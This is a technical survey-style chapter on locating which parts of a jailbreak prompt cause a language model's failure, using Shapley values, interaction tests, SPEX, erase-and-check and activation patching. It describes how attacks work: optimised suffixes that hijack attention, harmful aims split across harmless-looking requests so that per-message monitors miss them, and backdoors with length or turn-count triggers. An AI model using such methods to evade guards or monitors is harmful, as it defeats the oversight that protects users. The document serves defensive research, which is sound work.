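$$\text{ACE}(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t}\left|J(x_j) - J(x_j \mid do(t = \text{padding}))\right|$$

Here Nₜ is the number of those prompts, and J is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Every original prompt succeeded, so the score is the share of prompts in which replacing the token stopped the failure. On Llama-2-7B, the highest scores were close to 0.7 for optimised suffixes and at most 0.15 for fluent prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of suffix attacks is concentrated in a few trigger tokens, while fluent attacks depend on the meaning of the whole text.

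The difference is too large to dismiss as noise. Testing every token gives a prompt many chances to be stopped by accident. If each replacement had a 1% chance of producing a refusal at random, a 100-token prompt would count as stopped 63% of the time. Only 28% of the fluent attacks on Llama-2-7B were stopped, so such accidents must have been rare.

The cause of the difference is less certain than the difference itself. A sentence usually remains readable when one of its tokens is missing. If a single sentence made a fluent prompt work, replacing its tokens one by one might never stop the attack, and every score would be low. Scores would also be low if either of two sentences were enough on its own. The experiment is good evidence that fluent attacks rarely depend on one token, but sentence-level tests are needed to tell whether such an attack is distributed.

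Averaging over prompts that share a token also hides what happens in any one of them. A score of 0.5 could mean that the token is decisive in half the prompts and irrelevant in the rest. For 28% of the fluent attacks on Llama-2-7B, replacing a single token was enough to stop the attack, yet no token scored above 0.15, so the decisive token must have varied between prompts. A reviewer who has one prompt needs the result for that prompt. Averages for rare tokens are also unreliable, since a token that occurs in two prompts can score only 0, 0.5 or 1.

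The highest-scoring tokens for suffix attacks included "Sure" and pieces of the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Replacing a piece of a marker may change how the model processes the entire conversation, so the piece's high score could result from the damaged format rather than the attacker's choice of words.

Another of the survey's experiments complicates the idea that a few trigger tokens dominate suffix attacks. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each replacement changed the model's scores for its first output token, then trained a detector on summary statistics of these changes, such as their average, range and skewness. If a few tokens dominated suffix attacks, these statistics should be distinctive, making suffix attacks easier to detect than fluent ones. Instead, the detector's F1 score was 0.430 to 0.601 for suffix attacks and 0.798 to 0.868 for fluent ones.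 Zhao and colleagues suggest that differences in prompt length blur the statistics. The detector also relied on first-token scores rather than judged responses, so its results don't contradict those based on judged responses.

### Shapley values

Many highlighting tools give each span one score, and when spans act together, the score has to divide their joint effect somehow. The best-known rule comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game. For a wrapper with n spans, the Shapley value of span i is:

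$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[F(S+i+R) - F(S+R)\right]$$

N is the set of all wrapper spans, S is any group of them that doesn't include i, and F is the failure rate. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Start with the request, add the spans one at a time, and note how much the failure rate changes when span i arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. Two spans have only two orders:

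| Span | Change if added first | Change if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 |

The values for each prompt add up to 0.75, the effect of its whole wrapper, which is one reason the method is popular. But the two prompts get nearly the same scores even though their structures are opposite. With 50 responses per input, the 95% interval is about ±0.09 for A's value and ±0.11 for C's, so the measured values would usually be too close to tell apart.

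### Interactions

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to:

$$I(A,B) = F(A+B+R) - F(A+R) - F(B+R) + F(R)$$

For A and B, the interaction is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05, or +0.60. For C and D, it is 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.05, or −0.65. A positive interaction means that the spans have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. Fifty responses to each of the four inputs give 95% intervals of about 0.42 to 0.78 for A and B and −0.86 to −0.44 for C and D. These responses are plenty to distinguish the two structures, even though they couldn't distinguish the Shapley values.

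With two spans, a Shapley value equals the span's effect on the bare request plus half the interaction. A's value is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and C's is 0.70 − 0.325 = 0.375. Halving the interaction shares credit fairly, but an engineer can't tell from the resulting values whether disabling one span is enough.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Failure rates can't exceed 1, so two spans that each add 0.70 must have a negative interaction. Even if C and D together had made the model fail every time, their interaction would have been −0.45. Log-odds have no upper limit, and on that scale the interactions are about +2.4 for A and B and −3.8 for C and D, so the contrast between the prompts remains. A weaker interaction may appear on only one scale. If two spans each raise the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.40, and together raise it to 0.75, their interaction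 is zero in failure rates and about −1.0 in log-odds. A report of "no interaction" should therefore state the scale.

Interaction terms are harder to interpret with three spans. Suppose the earlier wrapper, where any two of three spans are enough, has a failure rate of 0.05 with zero or one span and 0.80 with two or three. Each pair has an interaction of +0.75, which makes the pairs look like separate compositional attacks. The three-way term, which corrects for what the pairs have already counted, is −1.50. A reviewer who saw only the pairwise terms would wrongly conclude that disabling one pair solves the problem, and the −1.50 is hard to interpret without the rest of the calculation.

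In Prompt 3, all interactions are zero and every sentence has a Shapley value of 0.075. Those scores describe the attack correctly. In a variant of the prompt, the failure rate stays at 0.05 until at least seven of the ten sentences are present, then jumps to 0.80. The sentences are still interchangeable, so each again has a Shapley value of 0.075, but deleting any one of them no longer changes the failure rate.

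### The cost of testing every group

Testing all combinations is practical only for a small number of parts. A wrapper divided into five parts has 32 combinations, or 1,600 responses at 50 per input. One hundred tokens form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Collecting 50 responses for each set of three would take about 8.1 million responses, and the interaction formula would also need responses for the pairs and single tokens.

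A larger search also raises the risk of false positives. If no pair among 100 tokens interacted, testing all 4,950 pairs at the 5% significance level would still flag about 250 of them, so any pair found by a search needs to be confirmed in a fresh test.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every group of spans by assuming that only a few groups matter. It shows why interactions are needed with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX finds that the two words together make the sentence positive.

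SPEX describes a model's output as a sum with one term for each possible set of inputs:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c_T$$

The inputs can be words, sentences or whole documents. S is the set that stays in the text while a mask replaces the rest, and f(S) is a score for the model's output. The sign of each term flips whenever one of the inputs in its set T enters or leaves the text. This is a form of Fourier transform, and the coefficients c are what SPEX has to find. If f is the failure rate, the running example has these coefficients:

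| Set | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | −0.175 | −0.1875 |
| B or D | −0.20 | −0.1875 |
| Both spans | +0.15 | −0.1625 |

The coefficient for both spans is a quarter of their interaction, and its sign reveals the structure. A conversion formula in a follow-up paper, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *ProxySPEX*, makes clear why Shapley values miss it:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

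The sum includes only sets with an odd number of members. The coefficient for a pair therefore has no influence on the Shapley values.

The search for large coefficients works in three steps:

1. SPEX runs the model on a structured collection of masked texts. The structure sorts the coefficients into groups and makes the sum of each group measurable. When few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
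2. It repeats the runs with particular inputs switched between kept and masked. Each switch either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which inputs belong to its set. The resulting pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX borrows an error-correcting code from digital communications, so it can often identify the set even when noise has corrupted some of the signs.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave a single large coefficient in groups that previously had several, and searches again.

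With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the number of model runs for n inputs is roughly:

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 n$$

This gives about 25,500 runs for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs increase the number of runs by only about half. Methods that enumerate interactions are generally limited to about 20 inputs.

Kang and colleagues used the coefficients to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the three-way interaction that SPEX ranked highest consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The R² results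 are evidence of faithfulness, and the match with people's choices is evidence of plausibility.

In one demonstration that resembles a safety investigation, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model was wrong 92.1% of the time, rejecting the statement that one should not pull the lever. Shapley-style scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggested that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The natural test of that explanation would be to replace all four words together.

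### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, which is still too many for a large model. They also found that when a large set has a big coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too, which reduces the number of runs needed. In film reviews and image captions, dropping one member from an important set left another important set more than 80% of the time.

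ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains a proxy, a substitute that takes little compute to run, to predict the results. The proxy is a collection of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Decision trees suit this kind of structure because they tend to build large combinations out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients are usually enough to match the full proxy's accuracy.

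It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to produce equally accurate explanations. Training the trees also takes time, so the overall speedup was smaller, at about three times on a small text classifier and five times on an image model. Across four datasets, its R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a regression method that gives each input one coefficient. LASSO is harder to beat than SHAP, the usual tool for estimating Shapley values. In the earlier SPEX experiments, SHAP's R² scores were below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

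ProxySPEX works best when the subsets of an important set also matter, and compositional attacks may fit this pattern. In Prompt 1, A and B have little effect alone, but their single-span coefficients are larger than the pair's because each averages over inputs with and without the other span. The method is weaker when a large set matters but its subsets don't, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. This could happen if a phrase made one role more effective and another less effective by the same amount, so that its average effect was zero.

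Butler and colleagues also got misleading pairs when they used the method to find training images that jointly affect an image classifier. In one case, their rule for finding images that work together picked out redundant bird pictures instead, because those pictures also interacted strongly within larger sets.

### Using these searches on jailbreaks

Neither paper tests jailbreaks. For generated text, both methods score how probable the original response is after masking, which takes one run per mask. That score can fall even if the model still produces equally harmful text in different words. Measuring failure rates instead, with 50 responses per mask, would require a million responses rather than 20,000 runs.

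Random masks also work poorly for attacks that need many spans. A random mask keeps each span about half the time, so an attack that needs five spans is intact in about one mask in 32, and an attack that needs ten is intact in about one in 1,024. In the second case, an effect of 0.75 would be divided among 1,024 coefficients of about 0.0007 each, far too small to distinguish from sampling error. A high R² on texts with half their words missing is also weak evidence of what happens when someone deletes one sentence from the full prompt.

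Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many coefficients matter, which is likely in a distributed attack. If the spans' effects add up, scoring each span separately describes the attack well, but each effect may be too small to measure. The most practical way to test a jailbreak is probably to keep the request fixed, divide the wrapper into a few functional parts and try every combination. Kang and colleagues did something similar in their question-answering tests, where they masked sentences in the source articles and left the question in place.

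### What erase-and-check certifies

SPEX and ProxySPEX sample from the possible deletions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which tries every deletion up to a chosen size, which lets it offer a guarantee. It flags the prompt if its safety filter flags the full text or any shortened version.

The guarantee follows from a simple observation. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, P, and the procedure tries every deletion of up to d tokens in the places where the attacker could have added them, one shortened version must be P itself. If the filter recognises P, the procedure flags the attack. In terms of averages over a collection of harmful requests, with α as the added text:

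$$\operatorname{E}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \geq \operatorname{E}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \leq d$$

The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests when they used DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the added tokens work together, so it covers compositional attacks as well as attacks with one decisive phrase.

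The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 100-token prompt, the counts are:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 20 |
| Up to 20 in one block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,750 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | About 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues' test prompts were evidently much shorter than this. Checking scattered deletions with DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. They knew of no actual attack that scattered individual tokens through a prompt. A fluent wrapper is a more realistic problem because it can surround the request with two long blocks. For two blocks of up to 200 tokens each in a 420-token prompt, there would be billions of versions to check.

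More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With deletions of up to 20 tokens from the end, erase-and-check labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the deletions could be anywhere in the prompt. Accuracy on safe prompts matters because a filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%.

The certificate covers only the filter's detection of harmful requests, so it doesn't establish whether the protected model would have failed, or why. The filter may also flag several shortened versions, so the procedure may not identify a single span.

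Kumar and colleagues offer a faster version that deletes one token at a time, choosing the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score. Twelve optimised tokens were enough to make the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful request, and nine rounds of this greedy deletion restored detection to more than 94%. The deleted tokens would be a reasonable candidate highlight for the guard, although this version has no guarantee.

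*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check against fluent jailbreaks on six newer models. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without a defence and 13.16% of the time with erase-and-check, whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end. We would expect this if the attacks had no removable suffix, but a decisive sentence near the beginning of the prompt would give the same result.

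### When a highlighted set is informative

In Prompt 3, the eight highlighted sentences out of ten account for 80% of the wrapper's effect, but so would any other eight. The test therefore has to compare the highlighted set with control sets instead of single control spans. Each control set contains the same number of unhighlighted spans, of similar length. When the highlighted set covers most of the wrapper, there may be too little unhighlighted text to build a control set, and the best substitute is random sets drawn from the whole wrapper.

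Every span in the set should also contribute. If a tool highlights A, B and a sentence of filler in Prompt 1, deleting all three stops the attack and keeping them with the request reproduces it, so neither test exposes the filler. Deleting the spans one at a time from the full prompt does expose it, because only the filler's removal leaves the failure rate unchanged. Restoring them one at a time after deleting all three doesn't, because A and B each do little alone. If the tool highlights C, D and filler in Prompt 2, single deletions make all three look useless, but adding each span separately to the request identifies the filler.

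The highlight should show how its spans are related, because marking A and B in the same colour as C and D would suggest the same repair for both prompts. "A and B are both needed" and "either C or D is enough" are short, testable explanations. Such explanations remain informative with three or four spans, as long as the spans make up a small part of the wrapper and the tool has checked the relationship on new responses.

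The variant of Prompt 3 that needs any seven of its ten sentences is a harder case. If a tool highlights seven of them, deleting those seven lowers the failure rate to 0.05, and keeping only those seven leaves it at 0.80, so the set passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. But all 120 possible sets of seven give the same results, so the tool's choice is arbitrary. The exact description of the attack is that any seven sentences are enough, which means an engineer can stop it by deleting any four.

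## When no span in the prompt is the cause

In every attack covered so far, the text that caused the failure was somewhere in the prompt, even if ten sentences shared the effect. But an attacker can also divide a harmful aim among several requests that are each acceptable. Or the failure can depend on a property of the input, such as its length, so that almost any words with that property would have caused it. In both cases, there is no correct span for even a perfect highlighter to mark in a single prompt.

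### A harmful aim divided among requests

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the divided attack formally. A user has a harmful aim, h, and sends the requests q₁ to qₖ:

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the requests on its left are enough to accomplish the aim h. The requests accomplish h together, but no single request does so alone.

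If each request gets an acceptable answer when sent in a new session, every prompt has a failure rate of zero, so no span can have a positive comprehensiveness score.

The definition does allow a single request to do some smaller harm. In one of the benchmark's runs, a user leads an agent through the theft of a company's financial data, with unrelated requests mixed in. The run has 72 messages, and Pramod and colleagues mark three points in it:

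| Marker | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence onset | The first agent message that commits to anything harmful | Message 25, on sending staff a deceptive email |
| Goal onset | The first agent message that commits to the whole aim | Message 67, on sending the stolen data to the attacker |
| Execution onset | The first tool call at or after the goal onset | Message 68, which sends the data |

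The harm window runs from the evidence onset to the execution onset. All three markers are on the agent's messages, because the user's words do no harm until the agent acts on them. The agent had already written the deceptive email at message 14, but a draft counts as preparation under the label.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors, which are models that read a run as it unfolds and score how suspicious it looks. The last two columns each use the most favourable threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs:

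| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that another step has extracted | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

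The monitor that judged the tasks together was the best at recognising harmful runs but the worst at locating the harm. Most misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. Some were only one message early, because the monitor flagged the user's request instead of the next message, where the agent committed to it. The labels are also uncertain. When two models labelled where the evidence began in 40 runs, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time. Still, an incident report that gave the first flagged message as the cause would often be wrong, even when the monitor had correctly judged the run harmful.

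### Evidence from a user's whole history

In their survey of jailbreak defences, Wang and colleagues class Token Highlighter as a token-level guardrail and GuardReasoner as a session-level one, meaning it considers the conversation so far. But a session-level guard starts afresh with each new session.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer memory helps. They had a model rewrite questions from a test of hazardous knowledge to be more harmful, then kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models with little safety training agreed on. About 1% survived, including 50 biology questions. In the attack, a strong model answers smaller questions and a weak model without safeguards combines the answers, so the harmful result appears outside the strong model. They measured that result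 by whether the combined answer was correct. With GPT-5 as the strong model, asking the questions directly produced a correct answer 1.3% of the time, compared with 45.3% when the questions were divided.

In the detection tests, a query counted as harmful if it came from a refused question and harmless if it came from one that models normally answer. The guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on single queries from divided questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

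Their alternative keeps a buffer of each user's 30 queries with the highest individual harm scores, out of a history of 10 to 400, and a classifier reads them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B. A simpler defence that read only the most recent queries failed when users sent many harmless queries after the harmful ones. The buffer worked better in this case, but its false alarms still rose considerably.

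Part of the gain probably comes from judging users instead of queries, since a history contains more evidence than one message. Because the buffer selects queries by their individual scores, however, it can discard the harmless-looking request that completes an attack when the history is long. Brown and colleagues built their users by sampling queries, and real histories may be harder to tell apart.

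In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and Lam (2026) found a larger difference on fragments of 24 real cyber-incident campaigns. A judge that read single messages was close to chance, while detectors that linked each user's sessions reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. The researchers had rewritten the fragments to get past the judge, so its poor result is no surprise. The detectors' scores are more informative because they show that the links between sessions still carried a signal.

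Judging messages one at a time also produces false alarms in proportion to the amount of ordinary traffic. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has 109 attack messages among about 1,100 sessions, about 1,000 of which contain no attack. A guard that wrongly flagged 5% of those harmless sessions would raise about 50 false alarms. The share of harmful sessions is surely much lower in real use.

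*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that gathering session-level evidence would require a provider to keep and search sensitive histories, which raises questions of consent, retention and access. A provider also cannot link requests that a user spreads over several accounts or companies, so an investigator may be unable to find the cause even though it exists.

### Removing a message or a whole history

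The removal and sufficiency tests still make sense for messages if the outcome changes from one prompt's failure rate to the share of repeated runs in which the combined outputs accomplish the aim.

In this invented example, the attacker sends four requests and could sometimes succeed without the model:

| Requests answered | Aim accomplished |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Any one | 0.20 |
| All except the first | 0.25 |
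| All except the third | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.80 |

The first request has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and the third only 0.05. Every request has a sufficiency gap of 0.60, the largest possible here, and by definition no single request could pass the sufficiency test. The removal test shows that the attacker needed the first answer, but thousands of people may ask the same question for good reasons, so the attacker's need for it is poor grounds for blocking the request or calling it malicious.

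Removing the whole history lowers the success rate by 0.60. This is what Brown and colleagues call misuse uplift, the attacker's success rate with the strong model minus the weak model's rate alone:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

T is a set of harmful tasks. Without the weak model's rate as a baseline, an evaluator would blame the strong model for tasks the attacker could have completed without it.

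Another test keeps every request the same and changes only what else the model can see. *Magnet* (2026) compares sending all the pieces of an attack in one conversation with sending each piece to a new agent. If the attack succeeds more often in separate sessions, the missing context accounts for the difference. Separating the pieces can also make an attack fail, so *Magnet* counts refusals separately from cases where the agent lost track of the task. For some models, splitting the goal didn't meaningfully raise the success rate.

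Removing a message from the middle of a conversation creates a further problem, because the later replies were responses to it. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) therefore edit some of the user's words, keep the rest fixed, and replay the conversation so that the model writes new replies. When they deleted the 15% of user words that their tool ranked highest, 84.3% of unsafe final responses became safe. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% safe, so about half of these failures were fragile enough to disappear after an arbitrary edit.

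The cause can also lie in the model's own earlier replies, which a tool that highlights only user text can't mark. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest of the conversation. They used 237 conversations about ordinary tasks, such as coding and mathematics, in which a model had done worse than when it got all the instructions at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. Li and colleagues note that these effects hold only for the recorded user messages. A real user or attacker would have reacted to the new replies.

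With agents, the experimenter must restore the files, accounts and running programs as well as the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a faulty restoration can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low rate of tool failure and in 20 at a higher rate, because the saved state omitted the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final graded outcome never changed, so the error might not have affected a safety test, but an experimenter can check this only by replaying the unedited history and comparing it with the original run.

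### Triggers that are properties of the input

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour implanted in a model through its training data and later activated by a trigger. The trigger is usually a word or phrase, which a good highlighter should find. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) examined models whose trigger was the length of the input.

Integrated gradients scores each token by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, it concentrated the score on the trigger word. In the model with the length trigger, it gave high scores to the tokens around and after the point where the text crossed the threshold. A reviewer would have seen ordinary words from a news story highlighted, although other words in the same positions would also have triggered the backdoor.

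Wen and colleagues treat these scores only as a clue, because they fit several explanations. To find the cause, they took news stories of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and left the words alone. They changed only the position numbers that the model uses to represent word order. The backdoor made the model label a story "World":

| Change to the position numbers | Stories labelled "World" |
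|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| 40 or 80 added to every number | 24.2% |
| Distances between tokens doubled | 81.7% |
| Distances between tokens tripled | 100% |

The first figure matches the label's natural frequency. Adding 50 padding tokens that the model could not attend to also changed nothing. The cause was therefore the apparent distance between the tokens the model attends to, which grows with length in ordinary text. Stretched positions are unnatural inputs, but if they only disrupted the model, it would be unlikely to output the attacker's label every time.

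A deletion test without controls can easily mislead. Suppose the failure occurs only when a prompt has at least 90 tokens. In a 95-token prompt, deleting any six tokens stops the failure, so whatever the tool highlights looks necessary. In a 400-token prompt, deleting 20 has no effect. Wen and colleagues saw the first pattern when they tested a defence that deletes improbable words. Its most aggressive setting cut the attack's success from 100% to 90.5%, but only because it shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9. Deleting control spans would reveal the mistake, because it stops the failure equally well.

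Length isn't the only such property. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that depend on how many turns a conversation has had:

$$g(t) = 1 \text{ if } t \in T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here t is the current turn number and T is the set of turns on which the backdoor is active. The formula does not depend on any word in the prompt. The trigger can also require the user's message to meet a condition, in which case highlighting the relevant words would be correct but incomplete.

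### Varying the words and the property separately

These cases suggest a check that needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter varies the property while keeping the suspect words, then varies the words while keeping the property. The invented failure rates below show what to expect:

| Suspect words | Property | Words are the cause | Property is the cause | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
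| Original | Present | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Original | Absent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Replaced | Present | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Replaced | Absent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The experimenter can vary prompt length by adding or removing neutral text around the suspect words, and vary the turn number by placing the same message after different numbers of harmless exchanges. Added text may have effects of its own, so a good test uses several fillers at several lengths. If length is the cause, the failure rate should rise at about the same length with every filler.

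The other half of the check needs a replacement with the same number of tokens as the original. Li and colleagues used this control when they replaced all of a model's earlier replies. Short replacements raised the average task score by 0.069 and same-length ones raised it by 0.068, so the shorter history can't explain the improvement.

Replacing only the highlighted span can't show that a property of the prompt causes the failure, because other words in the prompt may be the cause. The experimenter should also replace all the text with unrelated text that keeps the property. If the model still leaks the same data or takes the same unwanted action, no span in the original prompt was necessary for the failure. When the failure requires a harmful request, the experimenter has to keep the request, and the conclusion applies only to the text around it.

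### Reporting that no span is responsible

A tool that always highlights something, as Token Highlighter does, will be wrong in all of these cases. Language models that can return an empty answer often mark something anyway. Subramanian and colleagues asked models to mark the messages responsible for an unsafe outcome, and included 587 harmless conversations that contained safety-related language. The model that had taken part in the conversation marked something in 93.9% of them, a separate safety judge in 81.6%, and the tool the researchers had trained for the task in 42.2%.

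Unsafe conversations can lack a responsible span too. When building their benchmark, Subramanian and colleagues replaced candidate spans with neutral text and replayed each conversation. In 579 of 1,217 conversations labelled unsafe, no replacement lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.25. Many of those labels were probably wrong, since two annotators both confirmed only 41.9% of a sample from this group, compared with 84.2% where a span had a strong effect. Still, of the 117 test conversations that both annotators judged at least partly unsafe, 24 (about one in five) had no span or whole message that passed the replacement test.

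Those 24 conversations don't prove that no span was responsible. The researchers tested a limited number of candidates, one at a time, so they could have missed a span or a pair of interchangeable ones. A tool should therefore distinguish between finding no responsible span and having evidence that none exists:

| Result of the tests | What the tool should report |
|---|---|
| No tested span has a clear effect | No responsible span found, with the spans tested and the smallest effect the test could detect |
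| The failure survives replacement of all the words but stops when the property changes | No span is responsible; the property is |
| Each response is acceptable, but together they accomplish a harmful aim | No span in this prompt is responsible; the relevant messages are listed together |

Reporting that no span caused the failure is still useful to an engineer, who would otherwise waste time filtering a harmless phrase. It also protects a user whose ordinary words could otherwise be recorded as the cause of an incident. An evaluation should include prompts with a known responsible span and prompts without one, and report the error rate for each, to discourage tools from giving this answer whenever a case is difficult.

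## Following the span's effect inside the model

Editing a prompt can show that a span causes a failure, but not how it does so inside the model. One wrapper might hide the harm in a request, while another leaves the harm visible but suppresses the refusal. Both could have the same failure rates after every deletion and replacement. Researchers with access to a model's internal values can look for the difference by changing those values directly.

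Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates all the hidden states in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, but never later ones, to each token's hidden state. Then a small network, the MLP, processes each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the hidden state of the prompt's final token determines the first token of the response.

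### Activation patching

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. In the first, the model answers "Paris" to a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. In the second, it answers "Rome" to a prompt about the Colosseum. In the third, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information is.

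For a jailbreak, the two prompts can be the full jailbreak, x, and the plain request, x₀, which the model refuses. With F as the failure rate, the effect of one hidden state is:

$$\text{Effect}(l, i) = F(x) - F\left(x \mid do(h_i^l = h_{i'}^l(x_0))\right)$$

Here h is the hidden state at layer l and token i, and i′ is the matching token in the plain request. A large effect means the failure depended on the overwritten state. Copying in the other direction, from the jailbreak into the refused request, tests whether the state is enough to cause a failure.

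Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Overwriting a state in the jailbreak resembles deleting a span, and copying it into the refused request resembles keeping only that span. Components that work together, like A and B, or that can replace each other, like C and D, therefore show an effect in only one direction when patched individually.

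The second prompt determines what the experiment traces. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates where the model represents the language, while copying from a prompt about the Louvre locates where it represents the landmark. Copying from the plain request traces the whole wrapper. To trace only the role in span A, an experimenter would copy from a version of Prompt 1 that rewords A to remove the role.

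Patching can also measure how much of a span's effect passes through one place. In this invented example, the experimenter removes the role from A and then restores the hidden states of the prompt's last few tokens:

| Span A in the text | Source of the last tokens' hidden states | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The same run | 0.80 |
| Reworded without the role | The same run | 0.20 |
| Reworded without the role | The run with the original A | 0.70 |

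Rewording A lowers the failure rate by 0.60, and restoring the hidden states raises it again by 0.50. Most of the role's effect can therefore reach the response through the last few tokens.

### Attention knockout and optimised suffixes

Attention is the only mechanism that moves information between tokens, so blocking it cuts a route. The model gives each earlier token i a score s for its relevance to token j, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

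$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{k \leq j} e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Attention knockout stops token j from attending directly to token i by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Token i stays in the text. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which used the method to study how models recall facts, notes that when researchers block attention between two tokens at one layer, information may already have passed between them in an earlier layer.

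Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used knockout on optimised suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens from the chat template separate the user's message from the response. They took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2-2B and stopped these template tokens from attending to the suffix in any layer. The attacks consistently failed, whereas stopping the response tokens from attending to the suffix prevented only some of them. The path from the suffix to the template was therefore necessary. Because the suffix comes immediately before the template and the block covered every layer, information from the suffix had little chance of reaching the template by another route.

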